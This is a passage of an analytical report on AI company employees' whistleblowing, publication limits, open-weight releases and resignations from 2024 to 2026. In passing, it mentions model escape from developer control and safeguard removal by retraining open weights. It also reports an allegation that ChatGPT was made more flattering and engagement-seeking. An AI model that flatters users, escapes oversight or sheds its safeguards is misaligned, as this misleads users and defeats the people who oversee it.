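On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

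The signers argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because governments had little oversight and the companies kept most information about risks to themselves. Existing whistleblower laws mainly protected people who reported illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signers were legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested economic benefits.
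- The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- The company will support a culture of open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

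The last principle was the most controversial. The signers accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until one did. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who later criticised the company's subpoenas, thought this would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets on their own judgment. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they might publicise what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in discussions of product launches even though she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

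Achiam's worry is serious because much of a safety researcher's influence depends on hearing about plans early. Askell was describing objections that stayed inside a company, so her experience does not show that the trust would survive a public disclosure. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences.

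Aschenbrenner's dismissal shows why the signers did not think internal reporting was enough. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against espionage were poor, then shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the company gave him an official warning for sharing it and, when it fired him in April 2024, told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, and later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

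### What the companies adopted

No leading developer publicly adopted all four principles. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clause, and it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff. It later published its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published such a policy in full, and noted that it had done so only after the reports about its exit agreements.

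Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that the company had also included non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, but had never tied them to vested equity. It had begun removing them that June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. In a reply collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong administrator challenged this account, very confident that at least one agreement had plainly forbidden any mention of the clause. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had accepted a cash payment when he signed with Anthropic, and that the company released him from the agreement when he asked.

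In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. It already had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of the policy. These steps came close to the letter's first principle and partly met its second. Google declined to comment on the letter when it appeared.

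The letter probably encouraged some of these changes, but the revelations about OpenAI's contracts had already put every laboratory under pressure to check its own contracts. The companies mostly adopted protections for criticism and internal complaints. They did not promise to tolerate public disclosures of confidential information, which would have reduced their control the most.

### Staff support for SB 1047

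In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. In August, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator, about his AI safety bill, SB 1047.

The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue over severe harm. It would also have protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the two former employees told Wiener that its complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's position betrayed an earlier plan to use voluntary commitments as a template for legislation.

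In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Many were openly disagreeing with their employers. Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

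A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. Wiener had started with whistleblower protections and a public computing programme, two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, and added transparency rules later. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protections when the right-to-warn letter asked for protection against such gaps in the law. Staff therefore probably didn't introduce the idea, but they likely helped keep lawmakers interested in it by giving them a vivid example of how a company could silence people.

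### What California now protects

SB 53's whistleblower sections took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to frontier developers, which the law defines as those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a single model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the strongest protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Contractors do not qualify for the strongest protection, and an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not either.

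These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53's rules. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a risk meets the statutory threshold for "catastrophic" only if the model is foreseeably likely to contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

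They may take their evidence to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need "reasonable cause" to believe what they report, but don't have to prove it. According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, Lessig would have preferred the easier "good faith" test, which California applies only to anonymous reports inside a company.

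Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must set up that anonymous channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, according to the text on FindLaw. They must also share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must tell workers about their rights, including in a written notice each year.

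An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court to order the company to stop, and recover legal fees after winning. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof this way helps employees, since employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining.

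Suppose a researcher tests models for biological risks at a large developer in San Francisco. Even if her evidence is sound, whether SB 53 protects her depends on what she reports and to whom.

| Lena's report | Protected by SB 53? |
|---|---|
| She tells her manager that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a deadly virus, and that the company plans to release it anyway | Yes |
| She sends the same test results to the Attorney General, despite a confidentiality agreement | Yes |
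| She tells the Attorney General that the company skipped a test required by its published safety framework | Yes, as a suspected violation of SB 53 |
| She gives the virus results to a journalist or an outside evaluator | No |
| She tells the Attorney General that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves | Not as a catastrophic risk |
| She complains to the Attorney General that her team received 2% of the company's computing power after a promise of 20% | Probably not, unless the promise was in the published framework or the company misled the public about catastrophic risk |

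An older California law may also protect Lena. It covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager, so the complaint about teenagers could qualify if the chatbot's behaviour was illegal. But if she goes to the press, even with strong evidence of a catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not prevent the company from firing or suing her. It also does not cover contact with outside evaluators, one of the issues in OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

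Breaking the Superalignment promise about computing power was not clearly illegal, though only insiders could document that sort of problem. SB 53 helps most when a company has included its promise in the safety framework that the law requires it to publish and follow.

A protected report may achieve little if officials cannot judge it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* noted that the Attorney General's office would need the expertise to check a claim that a model could help someone make a bioweapon, and that the office was hiring an AI specialist. The public cannot yet tell how often employees have used the new route, but from 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports. No court appears to have ruled on a retaliation claim under SB 53 yet.

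### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and takes effect in January 2027. Legislators removed an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, but the state's general employment law already provides much of the same protection. That law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Someone who reports a risk to ten people could have a better claim in New York than under SB 53. However, they must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

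In the European Union, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. They can report inside the organisation or go straight to the authorities, and can go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office had opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. The rules are broader than California's on who can report and where, but they protect reports about breaches of the Act, not about every danger an employee sees.

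The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2024 Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could at times have stolen its most advanced models because of security weaknesses. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law was broken. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court to seek their job back and twice their lost pay. Employers could not make anyone sign these rights away.

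In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals. Other federal bills could weaken state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI rules for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, in return for a federal power to block dangerous releases. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's employment protections survive. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking senators to set binding safety standards and keep strong state laws. They said whistleblower protections also deserved attention, but did not include them in their minimum demands.

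## Research publication and open weights, 2023 to 2026

Publication rules restrict what researchers can report while they work at a company, unlike exit agreements, which cover what people can say after they leave. Several companies tightened their publication rules after ChatGPT made AI research commercially valuable. A separate dispute concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Other laboratories must spend time and money reproducing a method described in a paper, but downloaded weights give them a working system. Companies often restrict papers or weights but not both. Google, for example, delays some of its papers but gives away the weights of its small Gemma models.

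### Google DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind built its reputation on science, and in 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers. One person told Sifted that "the early premise was that you'd only be researching."

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher could not imagine the company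 now publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design underlying large language models at Google and its rivals.

Companies ordinarily keep valuable techniques secret, but holding back unfavourable results about Gemini would be more troubling because customers and regulators need that information. Google's researchers had made a similar complaint after the company dismissed Gebru in 2020.

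DeepMind responded that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily as before. That may overstate the change, since the reported embargo covers generative AI and lasts six months, but the stricter vetting could still affect other fields.

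DeepMind's managers made these rules, and researchers' complaints became public only afterwards. No petition on the scale of the Maven letter seems to have followed, and DeepMind has not announced that it will relax the rules. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind's London employees were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say.

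### Two disputes over research at OpenAI

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. He had led policy research and then advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and checked its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on every topic he thought important. He considered it reasonable for a company to set some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

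His other reasons were that he wanted to be less biased, that people discounted policy advice from someone with a financial interest in the industry, and that he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most, and still recommended OpenAI as a place to work for many people. His departure was therefore not simply a protest against censorship. He did not make his resignation conditional on any change to the rules, so its success can't be measured by whether OpenAI met a demand.

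OpenAI then broke up his AGI Readiness team. The company's economists, who had been part of that team until recently, moved under its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. A year later, the economists were at the centre of a dispute.

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on WIRED's reporting. WIRED's sources said at least one other member of his team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarised the main allegation, that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Cunningham went to METR, a nonprofit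 that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous analysis that helped the public and policymakers understand AI's economic effects. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was releasing AI as well as studying it, the company also had a responsibility to work on solutions.

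Kwon's argument would justify publishing a worrying forecast with a proposed remedy, but not omitting the forecast. The team's place in the company gives some reason for concern, because Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of OpenAI's relations with governments and the public, whose work is easier when the economic news is good. Chatterji's team announced that AI could save an average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. A favourable result is not evidence of suppression, though, and Gizmodo's account identifies no finished study that OpenAI blocked. The company had also published uncomfortable research in 2023, when its researchers estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their work tasks affected by language models.

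The allegation is plausible but rests largely on a farewell message and unnamed sources. Cunningham's departure brought it to public attention, but OpenAI has not announced any change to its review of economic research since he left.

### Why researchers disagree about open weights

Most researchers who complain about publication rules want more freedom to publish, but they agree much less about open weights. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, take opposite sides.

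LeCun argues that open models speed up science and keep a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone will depend on. University researchers can examine how an open model works internally, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier. Hinton opposes releasing the weights of the largest models because doing so removes the main obstacle for a malicious user, which is the high cost of training. Retraining a released model for a harmful purpose can be cheap.

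A company that sells access to a model through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, can cut off abusers. It loses that power once people have downloaded the weights, and users can remove many safeguards with a little further training. Much of the disagreement over releasing weights is therefore about how much a particular model would add to what a criminal could already do. Someone can reasonably support releasing a small model and oppose releasing a much stronger one.

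This division limits what staff can achieve together. Thousands of Google employees could sign a letter against Maven because they wanted the same outcome. A petition for or against open weights would divide colleagues, even those who all say they are acting for the public good.

### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

Meta's openness grew out of its research laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). LeCun joined the company in December 2013 as the laboratory's founding director, according to Fortune (2025). FAIR researchers built the first Llama language model, which Meta offered to approved academics in February 2023. Someone posted the weights online within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with few limits on commercial use. Joelle Pineau began directing the laboratory that year and became the public face of this approach, according to Fortune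 (2025). She announced her departure in April 2025.

FAIR's researchers favoured openness, and so did Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the company's shareholder votes. He argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Free models also kept Meta from depending on a competitor's technology. Since Zuckerberg and the researchers wanted the same policy, the Llama releases are weak evidence of how much power the researchers had.

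Their interests began to diverge in 2025. Llama 4, which Meta released that April, disappointed many users, and LeCun later admitted that its published test results had been misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta then hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. In July, Wang and a few other senior members of the laboratory discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, and developing a closed one instead, according to a New York Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. At its launch in April 2026, Meta offered outsiders only a private preview for selected partners, making it more restricted than rivals' paid models (Fortune,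 2026).

This is some evidence that insiders pressed for less openness, since they discussed the change nine months before Meta made it. But Wang was an executive Zuckerberg had hired to change the company's direction, so this was not pressure from rank-and-file staff. Behemoth's disappointing performance also gave Meta a reason to abandon it, whether or not the next model was open.

LeCun's plan to leave became public in November 2025, after those discussions but before Muse Spark's launch. The reasons he gave were mostly about research and management, although the timing would fit a protest against closed models. He wanted to pursue a different approach to AI at his own company. He also told the Financial Times that Wang had no experience of research or of what would be "attractive or repulsive to a researcher", as quoted in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr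 Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026). Pineau had announced her exit three months before the reported discussions, so she cannot have been reacting to them.

Meta's policy changed again after both had gone.

| Date | Meta model | Could anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Officially, only approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4, smaller versions | Yes |
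| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes |

Muse Glimmer is a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta made them by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the day Meta released the models, arguing that American restrictions were helping foreign laboratories. He wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open AI.

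In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that the company kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed and that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

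Meta returned to openness within months of LeCun and Pineau leaving, which suggests that its openness did not depend on them. Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the return mainly by competition with China. Researchers who remained at Meta may have argued for it privately, but the public record suggests that the decision was Zuckerberg's.

### Qwen after Junyang Lin

The Chinese technology company Alibaba also lost Junyang Lin, the person most closely associated with its open models. He had led its Qwen project since 2022 and done much to shape its open-source strategy. His team released a set of small open Qwen 3.5 models on 2 March 2026. Early on 4 March, he wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen" (quoted in Caixin's *In Profile*, 2026).

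The immediate cause seems to have been a reorganisation. Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* described a plan to break up a team that handled every stage of building a model. Separate groups would take over pre-training (in which a model learns from huge amounts of data), post-training (which refines its behaviour), and text and multimodal models. Lin would have managed less, and he believed the people working on these stages should collaborate more closely. Analysts also saw a conflict between Qwen's popularity as a free model and Alibaba's need to make money from it. This conflict may have contributed to the reorganisation, but Lin did not mention it in his farewell message.

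Alibaba's leaders held an emergency staff meeting that afternoon. Many members of the team could not accept that Lin had gone, according to translated passages from the Chinese technology site 36Kr that the programmer Simon Willison published. The chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted Lin's resignation and set up a task force, which Wu would help lead, to oversee Alibaba's main models. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*, the company promised to invest more in AI and to "double down on open source".

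Several other people left, although accounts of the departures differ. The Decoder, citing 36Kr, listed the coding specialist Binyuan Hui among those who left after Lin, while Caixin (2026) dated Hui's departure to January. Counting Hui among the March departures would therefore exaggerate the reaction to Lin's resignation.

Alibaba kept at least part of its promise by releasing Qwen 3.6, and by August Meta was comparing Muse Glimmer with the 27-billion-parameter version. But continued releases of small models do not show how open Alibaba will be with its best ones. It had already kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025, while Lin was still in charge.

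Lin influenced Alibaba's openness mostly through the ordinary authority of his job, so there is little evidence of who persuaded whom. His resignation may also have contributed to the public promise, since Alibaba made it while trying to calm his colleagues. But he is not known to have asked for the promise, and it largely continued an existing policy.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that allowed commercial use. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, whose staged release finished in 2019. The smaller model could run on a high-end laptop.

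Altman had signalled the change in January, less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Answering questions on Reddit, he said he thought OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and that the change was not the company's highest priority.

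There is no known staff petition for an open model, and Altman's answer suggests that employees were divided. Competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies better explains the timing. OpenAI also risked little revenue, because it kept its strongest models closed. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, which customers could use only through OpenAI and its partners.

Researchers had a clearer role in deciding whether the release was safe. Altman postponed it in July for more testing, explaining that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, imitating what a well-funded attacker might do. They concluded that even this version fell below OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk. The test addressed Hinton's objection by measuring what someone could do after retraining the model.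 OpenAI's managers still chose the threshold and made the final decision on the release.

### Does recruitment keep companies publishing?

Researchers build their careers on published work, so a company that publishes little might struggle to hire them. In his 2016 email, Sutskever defended sharing research "for recruitment purposes", which is direct evidence that OpenAI's founders once thought this way. It is harder to show that the same concern discourages companies from withholding research now.

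The most detailed figures are for DeepMind and come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of technical staff. Zeki analysed public information about 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In mid-2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 people in these roles for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it accounted for 49% of such hires in 2022–23 but 18.6% three years later. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers thought the rules might have weakened DeepMind's appeal.

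Hassabis had advised researchers in 2019 to vote with their feet, and many of his own staff were now leaving, but other things had also changed at DeepMind. Current and former employees told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google". Someone with that complaint might have left even if DeepMind had published every paper. The earlier figure may also be inflated, because Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in spring 2023. If Zeki counted transferred staff as arrivals, the later fall would look steeper than it was.

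Where researchers went after leaving DeepMind suggests that most were not drawn mainly by the freedom to publish. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish few details of how they train their main models, and Meta had by then moved towards closed models. Some researchers may have found more freedom in a particular field, since Anthropic publishes a lot of research on AI safety and on how models work internally.

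Closed companies have also hired very successfully. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. These ratios partly reflect how fast both companies were growing, but they are still evidence against the idea that secrecy prevents recruitment.

Recruitment probably still encourages companies to publish work that does little harm to their business. DeepMind's embargo fits this pattern because it delays the papers that competitors most want but leaves researchers other subjects to publish on. Alibaba's promise to its remaining staff suggests that managers also think openness helps retain employees. The freedom to publish was one of the best things OpenAI could offer researchers in 2016, when it was a nonprofit with no shares, but by 2026 its recruiters could offer stock instead.

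## Advertising, adult content and disbanded teams, early 2026

In the week of 9 February 2026, several prominent people announced that they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Journalists also reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive and closed a team. The people involved left for different reasons, and some did not leave at all. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* nonetheless described a pattern of people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethical concerns while their employers rushed out products. OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards initial public offerings, which made it easy to believe that the pursuit of revenue was pushing safety aside.

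### Hitzig and the incentives behind ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI said in January that it would test advertising on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go subscription. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that the company would not try to maximise time spent in the app. During the test, OpenAI would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

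The American test began on 9 February. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same day and explained why in a New York Times essay that week. She had worked for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models.

Hitzig did not object to advertising in itself, since models are expensive to run, but she worried about what OpenAI would do once it depended on the income. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". Advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had confided. She expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but feared that later ones would not, because OpenAI was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT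 ads*, 2026).

She cited Facebook as a precedent, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then weakened those promises as its advertising business grew. She also thought OpenAI was already optimising for engagement and making ChatGPT more flattering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Gizmodo noted that nothing held OpenAI to its privacy promises.

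Hitzig proposed using profits from some customers, such as businesses, to pay for other people's access. If that was not possible, she wanted either independent oversight with real power over how OpenAI used personal data, or a trust or cooperative that would control the data and have a legal duty to OpenAI's users. The subsidy would reduce OpenAI's need for advertising money, whereas the other proposals would leave that need in place but limit how the company could use personal data to meet it. OpenAI already had large subscription and business sales, but it also wanted ads to help pay for its cheaper tiers.

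Anthropic had also attacked OpenAI's advertising plan in Super Bowl commercials that promised Claude would have no ads. Altman replied that OpenAI would never run ads like the intrusive ones Anthropic depicted, and that advertising let people who could not afford a subscription use better models.

OpenAI went on to expand the programme quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Change to advertising in ChatGPT |
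|---|---|
| February | OpenAI starts its test in the United States |
| March | It announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| April | It stops blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice |
| May | It announces pilots in five more countries, including the UK and Japan |
| August | Ad revenue reaches a rate of $1 billion a year |
| October | Ads are available in 89 countries |

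The revenue figure comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives the number of countries and also reports more than 100,000 advertisers.

The April change is the best test so far of Hitzig's prediction. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* cites an analysis by the marketing firm SE Ranking, which found ads on about 29% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried. OpenAI still excludes sensitive conversations. In Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, a spokesperson said the company was not widely placing ads in medical, legal or financial conversations, and gave general questions about exercise or diet as examples of what it considered non-sensitive. OpenAI's *Ad policies* require healthcare advertisers to get its approval in advance.

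OpenAI therefore loosened a restriction within about two months of launching ads, much as Hitzig had feared. But it had described the health exclusion as a rule for the test, not as one of its lasting principles, and had said at launch that it would expand as its safeguards matured. The new rules do not allow advertisers to change answers or read chats. OpenAI could keep both promises and still profit from what people confide, because during the test it chose ads partly by matching them to a user's current conversation and past chats.

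Hitzig's resignation had no visible effect on the programme. Her essay appeared after the launch, and six weeks later OpenAI announced the first expansion abroad, saying that its measures of consumer trust had not fallen.

### Beiermeister and adult mode

Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, but OpenAI postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

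Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, opposed the plan. According to Tech Brew, she also raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report published on 10 February and recounted in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". According to CNN, OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with "any issue she raised while working at the company".

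The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. She objected before she was dismissed, so retaliation is possible, but the company could also have had a separate reason to dismiss her. Neither side has published the complaint or any findings. California's SB 53 had just taken effect, but it probably would not have protected her objections to adult mode, because they did not concern a catastrophic risk.

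OpenAI dropped adult mode less than three months after dismissing her. In late March, it confirmed to the Financial Times that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company said it wanted to carry out long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures:

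- Engineers struggled to train models that had learned to avoid sexual content. When they added explicit material to the training data, the models also described illegal acts, including incest and bestiality.
- Some staff questioned how the feature served OpenAI's mission.
- Advisers warned about unhealthy attachment and harm to mental health. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.
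- Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

OpenAI also could not reliably tell who was an adult. It estimated users' ages with AI instead of checking identity documents, and the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The same article put ChatGPT's underage users at 100 million a week. If that error rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors could have reached the explicit version. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the launch.

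Staff objected to adult mode before OpenAI stopped work on it, and press reports name their concerns as one reason. But the company had continued with the feature after dismissing the feature's best-known internal opponent, and it stopped only when it also faced technical failures, a hostile advisory board and sceptical investors. It shut down its Sora video app in the same week, which suggests a wider retreat from consumer products with poor returns. Staff pressure probably contributed, but the other problems could have been enough without it. Engineers may have had more influence by showing that the feature did not work than their colleagues had by objecting to it.

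The reversal may not be permanent, since OpenAI postponed its decision without ruling the product out. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

### The end of the Mission Alignment team

On 11 February, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team in recent weeks and moved its seven members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", a new role studying how AI will change the world.

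OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its goal of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Data Phoenix, the team's job was to explain the mission to staff and the public and to check that the company's own operations were consistent with it. It was separate from the Superalignment team, a technical research group that OpenAI closed in 2024.

OpenAI called the change routine, and Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up". He had publicly criticised OpenAI's subpoenas against nonprofit groups four months earlier, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company was punishing him, but no evidence of that has emerged and he kept a senior title. All seven members of the team stayed at the company, but OpenAI lost a group whose specific job was to compare its conduct with its mission, at a time when it was adding advertising and planning erotic chat.

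### What Sharma's letter alleged

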